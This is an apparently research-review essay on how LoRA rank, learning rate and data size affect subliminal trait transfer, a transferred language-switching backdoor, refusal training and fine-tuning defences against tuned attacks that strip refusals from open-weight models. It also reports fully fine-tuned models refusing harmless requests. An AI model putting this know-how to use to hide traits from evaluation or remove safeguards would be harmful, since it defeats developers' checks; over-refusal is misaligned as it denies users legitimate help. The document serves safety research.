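| Prompt in training | Prompt in the test | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
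|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 46.3 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 16.8 | 18.8 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 16.8 | 15.5 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 61.0 | 97.9 | 95.7 | 85.6 | 36.0 | 17.9 |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Claude | Claude | 46.0 | 65.6 | 74.4 | 67.2 | 56.5 | 42.1 |
| Empty | Empty | 13.1 | 19.9 | 16.0 | 14.7 | 12.6 | 11.4 |

A rank-8 student trained with the ChatGPT prompt named wolves 97.9% of the time with that prompt and 0.9% of the time with Qwen's. Anyone who tested it only with Qwen's prompt would think it had learned nothing. The 16 to 20% figures in the second row are probably the model's baseline rate of naming wolves under the ChatGPT prompt, since they hardly vary with rank. No prompt works best for every animal. With the ChatGPT prompt in both training and test, students of the cat-loving teacher never named cats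 more than 1.3% of the time.

Nief and colleagues switched the adapter on and off at individual tokens while the student answered, to find where the trait enters the computation. The student showed most of its preference for cats or eagles when the adapter was on only at the "Qwen" tokens of the system prompt, and lost the preference when the adapter was on everywhere except those tokens. The feed-forward matrices in the first half of the network were enough to produce the effect. When students had trained with an empty system prompt, the preference depended instead on the formatting tokens that surround every message.

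These tests suggest that the student tied the teacher's bias to tokens that appeared in every training example. If those tokens are missing from the test prompt, the adapter has little effect, so changing the prompt can hide the trait.

### One learning rate for every rank

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) retested the claim in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* and also published preliminary results in July 2026. Using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the 10,000 cat examples that Blank and colleagues had released, they first trained every rank at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and got the same inverted U. When they then tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer of the preference was strongest at the lowest ranks and fell steadily as the rank rose.

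The scaling convention explains the left side of the original curve. Both teams set α equal to r, and under the rule from *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, this makes the best learning rate proportional to 1/√r. If 2 × 10⁻⁴ is right for rank 16, rank 2 needs about 5.7 × 10⁻⁴ and rank 256 needs about 5 × 10⁻⁵. At the shared learning rate, the lowest-rank students therefore trained too little to acquire the preference. Sharing a rate would have been fairer if α had been fixed across ranks.

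But rank 2 did not always need a higher learning rate. With the ChatGPT prompt, rank-2 students reached 61.0% for wolves at the same 2 × 10⁻⁴. Some combinations of trait and prompt apparently need less training than others, which would also explain why the peak differed between animals.

The learning rate does not explain the high-rank end of the curve. Feng and colleagues found no transfer on the 10,000 examples at rank 256 or under full fine-tuning with any learning rate they tried.

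The result also depends on how the learning rate is chosen. Feng and colleagues chose the rate that gave the strongest trait at each rank, after excluding students whose answers had become incoherent. This tests whether a data set can pass on a trait at all. A developer would more likely choose the rate with the lowest loss on held-out number lists, so that rule better shows whether the trait would transfer in ordinary use. When they applied it, cat and dolphin preferences still transferred best at low ranks, but owl and dog preferences hardly transferred at any rank, because the rates with the lowest loss were too low for the trait to appear. These runs used one seed each.

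### Higher ranks need more unique data

After training on 25,800 examples from a teacher model that preferred cats, a model with a rank-1 adapter gave cats as its answer 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned model. With 500,000 examples, the preference transferred strongly under full fine-tuning and at every adapter rank Feng and colleagues tested, and the differences between ranks nearly disappeared. Full fine-tuning needed a million examples to transfer a preference for dogs.

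More examples also mean more training steps, so Feng and colleagues repeated the 10,000 examples for 40 passes, or about 6,100 steps, compared with about 780 steps for two passes over 25,800 examples. The preference kept rising slowly, but at the higher ranks it stayed below the level the shorter run reached.

A flaw in the released examples could have contributed to this result. Blank and colleagues had used the same random seed for every request, which made the lists less varied. The first number in each list had 6.7 bits of entropy, equal to about 100 equally likely values, compared with 9.6 bits, or nearly 800 values, in fresh data. But when Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment on fresh data, models with higher-rank adapters again acquired the preference only weakly.

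They appeal to implicit bias. A student can fit a small set of lists by memorising them or by adopting the teacher's preference, which makes all the lists slightly more likely. Each new list adds to what the student has to memorise, but the same preference helps with all of them. Low-rank adapters have less room to memorise, so they would learn the preference sooner.

The need for varied data may also be relevant to a disagreement about optimizers. Blank and colleagues found that subliminal learning in language models needs an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, but Nief and colleagues got similar transfer from plain gradient descent. In the retest, plain gradient descent at rank 8 transferred the cat preference from 100,000 unique examples but not from 10,000 examples repeated over the same number of steps. The failure with 10,000 examples fits the finding from Blank and colleagues, but it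 doesn't explain how Nief and colleagues succeeded with that many.

### Penalties that strengthen the trait

If limited room for memorising is what helps, other restrictions on the update should help too. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding penalties to high-rank adapters. Their L2 penalty is a strong form of weight decay, and their L1 penalty moves each trainable number towards zero by a fixed amount. The table shows results from single runs on 10,000 cat examples. Effective rank measures how many directions the update uses. The last column shows the result of keeping only the strongest direction in each matrix.

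| Adapter | Effective rank | Answers naming cats, % | With the strongest direction only, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 8, no penalty | 4.3 | 62 | 55 |
| Rank 128, no penalty | 36.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Rank 128, L1 penalty | 21.0 | 80 | 71 |
| Rank 128, L2 penalty | 1.4 | 78 | 72 |
| Rank 256, L2 penalty | 1.6 | 79 | 82 |

At rank 128, either penalty raised the trait from 0% to about 80%. A team that added such a penalty as a safety intervention, to keep the student close to its original behaviour, would have caused the transfer it wanted to prevent. Ordinary weight decay is unlikely to do this, because the experiment used L2 strengths from 10 to 1,000 and typical values are 0.1 or less.

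Restricting which layers get adapters can have a similar effect. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), AI research agents also found an inverted U over rank. When they confined rank-128 adapters to layers 0 to 13, the student was more likely to name cats than either the original model or a student with rank-128 adapters in every layer. This fits the finding that the early layers carry the trait.

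### What sampled answers miss

Most of these experiments count how often a student names the animal, which can miss a trait that is already developing. In one full fine-tuning run on 500,000 examples, the student almost never named cats for the first thousand steps and then seemed to acquire the preference suddenly, but the probability it gave to "cat" as the next word had been rising smoothly from the start.

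The usual way of sampling answers probably causes the delay. Qwen's default settings use nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most likely words, adding them in order until their total probability reaches 80%. Suppose two other words have probabilities of 50% and 32%, and "cat" has 10%. The first two total 82%, so the model can never answer "cat". If training doubles the probability of "cat" to 20% and lowers the other two to 44% and 28%, "cat" is included, and the model goes from never giving that answer to giving it about 22% of the time.

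*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in Qwen3-VL-8B, which handles images and text. Students of a teacher that hated owls never named the owl as their favourite animal in sampled answers, but they gave the owl a higher probability than the original model did.

The wording of the question can also hide a trait. Feng and colleagues report that many students answer "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but mention their teacher's animal in stories and everyday answers. This may help explain why the rank-2 student in the wolf table named wolves only 1.0% of the time, down from 8.9% before training.

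Many experiments also end before a thousand steps. Three passes over 10,000 examples take about 450 steps, so sampling the model's outputs at the end of such a run could show no transfer even if the probability were rising. This comparison is rough because the longer run used a different learning rate schedule.

### Preference training and a hidden backdoor

Subliminal learning can also happen through preference data. The experimenter scores each existing pair of answers by how much a prompt about loving owls increases the teacher's preference for the better answer. The student then trains with DPO on the highest-scoring pairs, whose text seems unrelated to owls.

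In the July experiments on the small model OLMo-2-1B, this reversed the effect of rank. Higher-rank students mentioned owls more often in stories and everyday answers, though not in one-word answers. The reversal did not appear in the fuller study, which used four existing preference data sets and a set of newly written pairs. Transfer fell with rank on some of these data sets and stayed roughly flat on others. Wherever the preference transferred at all, low-rank adapters transferred it more strongly than full fine-tuning. The two rounds used different coherence rules. These rules determine which learning rates count at each rank, so changing them can alter the rank curve.

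The inverted U reappeared with a more complex trait, even after tuning. Feng and colleagues used a teacher based on Qwen3.5-9B with a backdoor that made it answer in French whenever a question contained a female name. They trained students to match the teacher's predictions on 90,740 number lists over 16 passes. The backdoor transferred best at ranks 3 to 8, less well at ranks 1 and 2, and progressively less from rank 32 upwards. Full fine-tuning did not transfer it at any learning rate, even though those students matched the teacher's predictions as closely as the LoRA students did.

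Feng and colleagues suggest that the best rank depends on how many directions a trait needs. One or two directions account for most of an animal preference, while the backdoor teacher's update needs about three. But they tested only one backdoor teacher, whose adapter had rank 8, so the best student rank might instead depend on the teacher's rank. Transfer was still rising when training ended, and full fine-tuning was run with only one seed.

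### How much of the original claim survives

The retest refutes the claim that subliminal learning exists only in LoRA. After training on a million examples from a teacher that preferred owls, a fully fine-tuned student named owls 86% of the time. The inverted U between LoRA rank and the transfer of animal preferences also doesn't always hold. When each rank has a suitable learning rate, transfer is no longer weaker at low ranks.

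At small data sizes, however, rank still has a large effect. With 10,000 examples, LoRA at rank 32 and above barely transferred the cat preference even after tuning, and full fine-tuning did not transfer it at all, so the original observation is still correct at that size. The effect of rank also depends on how the teacher got its preference. When Feng and colleagues added a trained direction to the teacher's activations instead of using a system prompt, 10,000 examples were enough to transfer the preference at every rank from 1 to 256 and, usually less strongly, under full fine-tuning.

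The dependence on context also stands, because Feng and colleagues tested their students with the same default system prompt used in training. It is still unknown whether a student trained on a million examples would keep its preference under a different prompt. If it did, the results in the wolf table might partly reflect small data sets too.

### Testing a filter at the wrong settings

Suppose a developer applies a filter that removes nothing from the 25,800 cat examples, then fully fine-tunes a student on them. The student names cats 3% of the time, so the filter looks perfect. If the developer compares this with the 87% from a rank-1 adapter trained on unfiltered data, the filter seems to have reduced the trait by 84 percentage points. Using a rank-2 adapter at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, or changing the system prompt between training and testing, could also make the filter look effective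 when it isn't.

If the developer trained one student with the filter and one without it at the same settings, both would name cats 3% of the time, which would expose this mistake. But those settings would also hide the effect of a filter that works, so the developer should test at a rank and learning rate where transfer is strong.

A filter can also reduce transfer just by shrinking the data set. If it discarded 60% of the 25,800 examples, about 10,300 would remain, which is close to the size at which models with LoRA ranks of 32 and above barely acquire the preference. At those ranks, deleting the same number of examples at random might therefore reduce transfer equally well.

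Feng and colleagues report one case in which a filter's apparent strength did depend on rank. The data came from a method called phantom transfer. A model with a system prompt favouring Catholicism answered ordinary instructions, and a judge model removed answers that hinted at the preference. The original filter missed some hints, including words such as "grace" and "reverence". Feng and colleagues generated new answers in the same way and filtered them with a different judge. Rank-1 students of Gemma-3-4B trained on the new data named Catholicism about half as often as those trained on the original data, and the gap was wider at rank 256. A team that tested only rank 256 would have overestimated how well the new filter protects low-rank students. The comparison used one seed, and the answers had changed along with the filter.

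Proposed defences that act during training face the same problem. *measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* describes the effect as very brittle, since changing any one of many experimental variables can remove it. A defence might therefore succeed only because it disturbs one of those variables. *Liminal Training*, which proposes a defence, found that Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters acquired the trait sharply within the first 10 to 20 steps. In the full fine-tuning run on 500,000 examples, the trait appeared in sampled answers only after a thousand steps. A defence that protected only the first few dozen steps might work in the first setting and fail in the second.

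## Refusal training and fine-tuning defences measured through adapters

Refusal training can weaken a model's other abilities. Two papers from 2025 report that LoRA largely avoids this loss and that full fine-tuning does not. Both results depend on how carefully each team ran full fine-tuning. The measured strength of defences meant to keep a model safe when somebody else fine-tunes it likewise depends on how that person trains.

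### Refusal training for reasoning models

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, studied models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Training a model to reason often weakens its refusals. Refusal training to restore them then tends to weaken the model's reasoning, a loss earlier researchers named the "safety tax". Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained three reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on harmful requests paired with refusals. All three had already been trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1. They measured safety on 310 requests from the StrongREJECT test, and ability on competition mathematics, science questions and programming problems.

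Both training methods made the models much safer. Full fine-tuning lowered their reasoning scores, while a rank-1 adapter on the feed-forward matrices kept the scores close to the original, with slight drops in a few cases. Xue and Mirzasoleiman attribute this difference to the rank of the updates. In most layers of the 14B model, the full fine-tuning update had a stable rank of about 40 to 100. Stable rank, the squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of the largest singular value, roughly counts the directions that contribute substantially to the update. Earlier work suggests that refusal needs only one or a few directions, so changes in the other directions may be unnecessary and interfere with reasoning.

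The learning rate may be a simpler explanation. Both methods used 5 × 10⁻⁵, although full fine-tuning usually needs a rate about ten times lower than LoRA does. Xue and Mirzasoleiman plotted the results after every pass through the data, five for full fine-tuning and ten for LoRA. These plots show whether stopping earlier would have helped, but not what a lower rate would have done.

Excessive refusal may also account for some of the lost ability. An earlier programming test began each of the model's answers with a phrase that introduced a Python script. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed the phrase, partly because the phrase made the fully fine-tuned model write code when it "would otherwise often refuse to answer". They suspect that the phrase explains the high programming scores that another team had reported for such a model. If so, the model could still program but had learned to decline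 harmless requests. That is still a problem, but training for fewer steps or at a lower learning rate might avoid it without an adapter.

### A theorem about training to convergence

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also analyse a linear model that already performs a base task (standing for reasoning) and then trains on a new one (standing for refusal). The inputs that matter for the two tasks lie in perpendicular subspaces. When full fine-tuning converges, the model performs the new task perfectly and has forgotten the base task. A LoRA adapter whose rank r is at least the rank r_new that the new task needs satisfies

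base-task loss ≤ C(r − r_new)/D + small terms,

where C is the loss from always predicting zero and D is the stable rank of the base task's weights. Each spare unit of rank lets training erase one strong direction of the base task. This does less damage when the base ability is spread over many directions, as reasoning may be.

Full fine-tuning forgets here because the new task's inputs contain weak noise in the directions that the base task uses. Shrinking the weights in those directions reduces the error slightly, so training slowly takes them to zero. Under gradient flow, the distance from the new task's solution shrinks in proportion to exp(−2a²t), and the base task's weights shrink in proportion to exp(−2b²t), where a is the strength of the signal in the new task's inputs and b is the strength of the noise.

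Suppose b is a tenth of a. When the squared error on the new task has fallen by 99%, the base task's weights have shrunk by only 2.3%, and the base-task loss is about 0.05% of C. Full fine-tuning stopped at this point causes almost no forgetting. The theorem is correct for converged models, but it gives little reason to prefer LoRA to full fine-tuning with early stopping.

### Refusal training for ordinary chat models

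The theory predicts that LoRA will help less when the ability to be preserved is simpler. Consistent with this, Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that LoRA gave no good balance between safety and usefulness in Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-following model. However, *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that LoRA refusal training worked well on instruction-following models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The two studies differ in model size, learning rate and tests, so LoRA's failure on the small model only weakly supports the theory.

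Mou and colleagues trained models on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts, each paired with a safe answer. These prompts disguise harmful requests to get past refusals. For some fully fine-tuned models, they added 12,000 general examples to the training data. The figures below are percentages.

| Model and training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Mathematics | General knowledge | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
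| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 18.30 | 45.8 | 54.5 | 68.6 |
| Full fine-tuning, safety data | 0.05 | 32.6 | 9.3 | 66.3 |
| Full fine-tuning, safety and general data | 15.30 | 42.0 | 63.4 | 64.6 |
| LoRA, safety data | 0.45 | 45.6 | 53.5 | 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 40.05 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 80.9 |
| Full fine-tuning, safety data | 0.05 | 60.4 | 67.2 | 79.7 |
| Full fine-tuning, safety and general data | 16.25 | 61.4 | 68.8 | 79.9 |
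| LoRA, safety data | 7.80 | 70.2 | 69.5 | 81.2 |

With LoRA, Llama was almost never jailbroken and lost almost no ability. The fully fine-tuned Llama scored 9.3% on general knowledge. Forgetting alone cannot explain that score, because guessing among the test's four options would give 25%. Mou and colleagues read some of the answers and found that the fully fine-tuned models often refused harmless requests.

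On Qwen, full fine-tuning on safety data also cut successful jailbreaks further than LoRA did, to 0.05% compared with 7.80%. If full fine-tuning had stopped when jailbreaks fell to 7.80%, the model might also have kept its mathematical ability. The runs with general data do not test this, because the extra examples changed what the model learned as well as how safe it became.

Mou and colleagues tuned more carefully than Xue and Mirzasoleiman did. They used learning rates of 10⁻⁶ for full fine-tuning and 10⁻⁵ for LoRA, and mention extensive experiments in which high rates caused forgetting under full fine-tuning. But they published results for only one rate per method. Plotting ability against safety for several rates and stopping points would show whether LoRA gives more ability than full fine-tuning at the same level of safety.

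LoRA preserved more ability than full fine-tuning. Its weight update had the larger Frobenius norm in most layers, but it changed the activations less on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks. Update size therefore cannot explain the difference in ability, and the directions of the update probably matter.

### Is the separate safety subspace learned?

Mou and colleagues conclude that LoRA puts safety into a subspace nearly perpendicular to the one the model already uses. In each matrix, they computed the cosine between each of the update's eight strongest input directions and each of the original weights' eight strongest. Even in the matrices with the most overlap, the largest cosine was typically below 0.1 for LoRA, whereas it was generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

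LoRA's random initialization could produce most of this separation. Every input direction of the product BA is a mixture of A's rows, which start out random. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. If the adapters cover all 224 attention and feed-forward matrices of Llama-3.1-8B, there are about 14,000 cosines, and the largest would be around 0.06 by chance. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, A's rows move slowly, so a short run may leave them close to random. The separation might still protect the model's abilities, but if it comes from the initialization, LoRA would produce it with any training data.

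One experiment by Mou and colleagues suggests that the training data also matter. Adapters trained on 4,000 finance or programming examples overlapped more with the original weights than the safety adapter did, and they damaged general abilities more. Measuring the overlap of an untrained adapter would show how much of the separation exists before training. Another useful test would be refusal training through PiSSA, which starts in the strongest directions of the original weights. If this preserved general abilities equally well at a suitable learning rate, the separation would not be necessary.

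Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried to increase the separation by removing everything along the 64 strongest input and output directions of the original weights from finished LoRA updates. This made the models less safe, so they scaled up what remained. The balance between safety and reasoning improved modestly on some tests and got slightly worse on another. At least some of the safety effect apparently depends on directions the model already uses, or on the size of the update.

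### Testing whether two methods are equivalent

Xue and Mirzasoleiman describe LoRA's safety as comparable to that of full fine-tuning. An ordinary significance test cannot show that the two are comparable, because it tests whether the data rule out a difference of zero. A small, noisy study often cannot rule that out even when the true difference is large.

In an equivalence test, researchers set a margin before seeing the results, which is the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the methods. If the whole interval lies inside the margin, the methods count as equivalent. If it lies entirely outside, they are not equivalent, and if it crosses a boundary, the result is inconclusive. Using a 90% interval is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the margin.

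*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* applies this method to models that classify prompts as safe or unsafe. Its main test used a 400-million-parameter encoder (a model that reads text but does not write it), 29,095 training examples, and 15 random seeds for each method. The margin was ±2 percentage points. Scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on safe prompts and on unsafe ones.

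| Learning rates | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Difference (full − LoRA) | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional (2 × 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻⁵) | 82.57 | 84.63 | 2.06 | 1.17 to 2.95 | Inconclusive |
| Chosen by search (5 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁶) | 84.45 | 84.07 | −0.37 | −0.75 to 0.00 | Equivalent |

The first interval is wide because LoRA's scores varied so much between seeds. Their standard deviation was 1.99 points, compared with 0.39 for full fine-tuning, so the standard error of the difference is

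√(1.99²/15 + 0.39²/15) ≈ 0.52.

Multiplying by 1.70, the critical value for 28 degrees of freedom, gives an interval of 0.89 points on either side of 2.06. The result also depends on the margin. It would have been "not equivalent" with a margin of 1 point and "equivalent" with a margin of 3, so a researcher who chose the margin afterwards could have reported either.

The search covered six learning rates for each method, with five seeds per rate. Each method scored best on separate validation data at a quarter of its conventional rate. Switching to that rate raised LoRA's score by 1.88 points and cut its standard deviation across seeds from 1.99 to 0.65, but lowered full fine-tuning's score by 0.56 points. The two conventional rates already had the recommended ratio of ten to one, but too high a rate reduced LoRA's score more. At five times the conventional rate, LoRA scored 68.0% on the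 validation data and full fine-tuning scored 83.2%.

Using separate data for the search was important. An earlier search on the test data had improved LoRA's score by 1.04 to 1.34 points, but picking the best of several noisy scores could by itself have produced a 1.03-point gain.

The equivalence applies only to this encoder and to prompts like those it trained on. At the conventional rates, the LoRA encoder wrongly flagged 37.9% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts, compared with 27.1% for full fine-tuning. Equal accuracy on familiar prompts does not show that this gap also closed. A matching model that can write text did not get its own search. On that model, full fine-tuning led by 2.65 points when training covered only the verdict, but the gap disappeared when training added a one-sentence reason after the verdict. Adding a meaningless sentence of the same length did not help LoRA,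 so the extra words alone do not explain the improvement.

Many safety tests are too small to show that two models are equivalent. If each model gave harmful answers to 5% of StrongREJECT's 310 requests, the 90% interval for the difference between them would extend about 2.9 points either way, assuming the two sets of answers are independent. That interval is too wide to establish equivalence within 2 points, and it leaves out variation between training runs.

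### Weak baselines for fine-tuning defences

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data are harmless, and many defences try to prevent this. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) points out that researchers usually run these fine-tuning experiments once, with fixed settings, and have rarely explored the learning rate or optimizer. Results conflict even on the effect of longer training. One team found slightly less harmful behaviour after five passes through the data than after one, while another found that harmful behaviour generally increased with more passes.

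Kim and colleagues attribute much of the damage to poor training settings, because better settings alone prevented most of it in their Llama-2 experiment. A defence tested against a badly tuned baseline may therefore get credit for protection that better settings would also have given.

### SaLoRA blocks some output directions

Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, add a fixed safety module to the adapter. They run about 300 harmful prompts and their safe answers through the original model and find the 32 strongest directions in each layer's output. These form the columns of a matrix U. The module multiplies the adapter's output by

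C = I − UUᵀ,

which removes anything the adapter would write along those directions. Because the module makes learning harder, SaLoRA also starts A and B from parts of the original weights that are relevant to the new task. It subtracts the starting product from the frozen weights, as PiSSA does.

After training on harmless instructions at rank 16, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 23.7% of harmful prompts with LoRA and 3.5% with SaLoRA. A smaller update is unlikely to explain the difference. If an update were spread evenly over 4,096 output directions, removing 32 of them would reduce its squared size by only 0.8%.

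PiSSA is a useful comparison for SaLoRA because it has similar starting values but no safety module. After training on commonsense questions at rank 64, the PiSSA model answered 65.9% correctly and gave harmful answers 10.1% of the time. The figures for the SaLoRA model were 65.7% and 0.7%, so it was safer without learning less.

This does not show that the blocked directions are specific to safety. The strongest output directions for harmful prompts are probably strong for other text as well. A module built the same way from harmless prompts would serve as a control. SaLoRA may also do more than preserve existing behaviour, since Mistral-7B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 47.8% of the prompts before fine-tuning and only 31.7% after fine-tuning with SaLoRA. Measuring how often the fine-tuned model refuses harmless prompts would show whether it had become better at recognising harm or simply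 refused more often.

### SafeLoRA projects the update

Safe LoRA projects a finished update onto an alignment subspace without additional training. The subspace comes from the weight difference between a safety-trained model and its base version. The method changes only layers where the similarity between the original and projected updates is below a threshold. *Safe LoRA* (2024), which introduced the method, reports that it reduced harmful behaviour and kept the models useful after fine-tuning on purely malicious or mixed data. The paper hypothesises that the parts of an update outside the subspace cause the loss of safety.

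For an exact projection P, the similarity is also a measure of shrinkage:

cos(ΔW, PΔW) = ‖PΔW‖ / ‖ΔW‖.

With a threshold of 0.5, SafeLoRA shrinks the update by more than half in every layer it changes. The size and direction of the update always change together, so comparing SafeLoRA with plain LoRA cannot separate the effect of changing the size from the effect of changing the direction. The missing control would shrink the updates in the same layers by the same amounts without changing their directions.

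*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) comes close to such a control. It compares projection onto the main alignment directions with random projections that keep the same squared size. The alignment directions preserved more usefulness than the random ones after training on useful data, but also more harmfulness after training on harmful data. They therefore seem important for learning in general, which makes it more likely that SafeLoRA's protection, where it works, comes from shrinking the update.

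The threshold also strongly affects the result. *SafeMERGE* (2025) tuned it between 0.1 and 1.0 when rerunning SafeLoRA as a baseline. In another rerun, a threshold of 0.35 changed so few layers that the results almost matched those of plain LoRA.

### CSULoRA shrinks the update by parts

That second rerun comes from Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, who propose a softer version of the projection. CSULoRA also starts from the difference between the safety-trained and base weights, but uses its main input directions as well as its main output directions. This splits an update into four parts, depending on whether each part lies inside the input subspace, the output subspace, both or neither. The method keeps the part inside both subspaces and multiplies each of the others by

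γ = 1/(1 + λ), with λ = E_part / (E_both + 0.05·E_total),

where E is the squared size of a part. The larger a part is compared with the one inside both subspaces, the more it shrinks. The table works through an invented update.

| Part of the update | Squared size before | Multiplier | Squared size after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside both subspaces | 10% | 1 | 10.0% |
| Inside the output subspace only | 20% | 0.43 | 3.7% |
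| Inside the input subspace only | 20% | 0.43 | 3.7% |
| Inside neither | 50% | 0.23 | 2.7% |
| Whole update | 100% | | 20.0% |

The update's squared norm falls to a fifth of the original, so its norm falls to 45%. Multiplying an ordinary adapter's scale by 0.45 would give an update with the same norm without retraining, but Marchenko Breneur and colleagues do not report this control.

The study trained two models on 20,000 examples, 1,000 of them harmful, and reran the other methods for comparison. All figures are percentages, and "not refused" is the share of 520 harmful prompts that a model did not refuse.

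| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, instructions followed | Llama-3.2-3B, not refused | Gemma-3-4B, instructions followed | Gemma-3-4B, not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.57 | 2.69 | 76.50 | 2.50 |
| Plain LoRA | 82.96 | 60.58 | 84.42 | 48.85 |
| SafeLoRA | 80.89 | 62.12 | 85.06 | 4.04 |
| SaLoRA | 81.59 | 40.58 | 85.00 | 54.62 |
| CSULoRA | 79.20 | 1.73 | 85.78 | 1.35 |

CSULoRA restored refusals on both models. On Llama it lost 40% of the instruction-following gain from training, as one would expect from a smaller update. On Gemma it lost none of that gain, but a smaller update could still explain the result. Harmful examples were only 5% of the data, and the model may stop refusing only once the update passes a certain size, so shrinking the whole update uniformly could restore refusals without losing much else.

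SafeLoRA worked on Gemma and failed on Llama at the same threshold of 0.5. The number of layers it projected in each model might explain the difference. SaLoRA did much worse in Marchenko Breneur and colleagues' tests than in its original ones, but they used only 64 safety examples and applied adapters only to the attention matrices. They also used one seed and detected refusals by matching phrases, so they did not check whether the remaining answers were harmful. CSULoRA's apparent improvement on the original Llama model, from 2.69% to 1.73%, is a difference of five prompts.

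### Defences against someone who tunes the attack

SaLoRA, SafeLoRA and CSULoRA protect a model only if the person fine-tuning it chooses to use them. Anyone can train an open-weight model with a plain adapter instead, so a defence against deliberate misuse has to be in the released weights. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced one such defence, TAR, and described it as the first to withstand the rigorous attacks in the paper's evaluation.

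Later that year, Qi and colleagues examined defences of this kind in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that modest changes to the evaluation, such as a different random seed or fine-tuning setup, could defeat safeguards that had looked durable. A later review by Casper and colleagues found that papers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other teams ran the attacks.

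*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) therefore tunes the attack separately for each model. In most of its tests, an automatic search tries 40 settings for every pair of model and attack. It keeps the one that produces the most harmful answers, provided the model loses no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge and reasoning test. Without this limit, the search can choose settings that make a model comply with harmful requests but leave it too damaged to help with them. In one search without the limit, for example, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 59% to 18%.

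StrongREJECT's automatic judge rates each answer from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly it complies with a harmful request. For each of the 21 models in the main comparison, at least one attack reached an average score above 0.74. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models with about 8 billion parameters, and none reliably withstood the attacks. TAR reduced the average score across malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but had no effect on the other two models.

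The released version of TAR did somewhat better, lowering the worst score by 0.12. But this model scored about 0.18 on the general test before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of the drop came from the model not following the required answer format, but it also got more answers wrong. The judge gives higher harmfulness scores to specific and convincing answers, so a less capable model would score lower even if it refused nothing.

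Hossain and colleagues then tested Booster and a version of TAR against a weakened LoRA attack that used few training steps and little harmful data. They tuned the defences against this attack, then searched again for the best settings of both the weakened and the full-strength attack. Booster lowered the score after the weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. After the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 with every version of both defences. Testing only the weakened attack could therefore make Booster appear to nearly solve the problem on Qwen3-8B.

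The weakened attack is still a reasonable model of accidental damage, such as when a company fine-tunes on customer data that contain a few harmful examples. Booster may be useful there, but even the tuned version lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on the general test by 0.08. Given Kim and colleagues' results, the company would have good reason to compare Booster with a lower learning rate before accepting that loss.

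## Controls that separate the intervention from the adapter

One way to tell an intervention's effect from the adapter's is to rerun the defence's baseline at a lower learning rate. A more direct test is to train models with and without the intervention, using each of two adapters, and check whether the intervention's effect changes.

### A floor can look like an interaction

Under any one adapter, the intervention's effect is H₀ − H₁, the drop in the rate of harmful answers. The interaction between intervention and adapter is the difference between two such differences:

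interaction = (H₀ − H₁ under adapter 1) − (H₀ − H₁ under adapter 2).

It is zero if the intervention lowers the rate by the same number of points under both adapters. The figures in the table are invented and assume 400 test questions per model.

| | Harmful answers without the intervention | With it | Drop | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter 1 | 24% (96) | 6% (24) | 18 points | Three quarters |
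| Adapter 2 | 2% (8) | 0.5% (2) | 1.5 points | Three quarters |

A team would report a strong effect if it used only adapter 1 but probably none if it used only adapter 2, where a difference as large as 8 against 2 would arise by chance about one time in nine if the intervention did nothing. The intervention removes the same share of harmful answers under both adapters, even though the interaction of 16.5 points, more than six standard errors, suggests that its effect depends heavily on the adapter. The interaction is large because the untreated model learned so little bad behaviour under adapter 2 that no intervention could have lowered its rate by more than 2 points.

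*Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, a paper about psychology experiments, explains that interactions can appear or disappear depending on the scale, including near floors and ceilings. Percentage points matter to a company deciding whether to release a model, while ratios often suit claims about how an intervention works. But even as a ratio, the effect with adapter 2 is too imprecise to be useful. With 8 harmful answers before the intervention and 2 after, the 95% interval runs from a 95% reduction to a 17% increase. It would be better to choose a second adapter or learning rate that makes the untreated model misbehave often.

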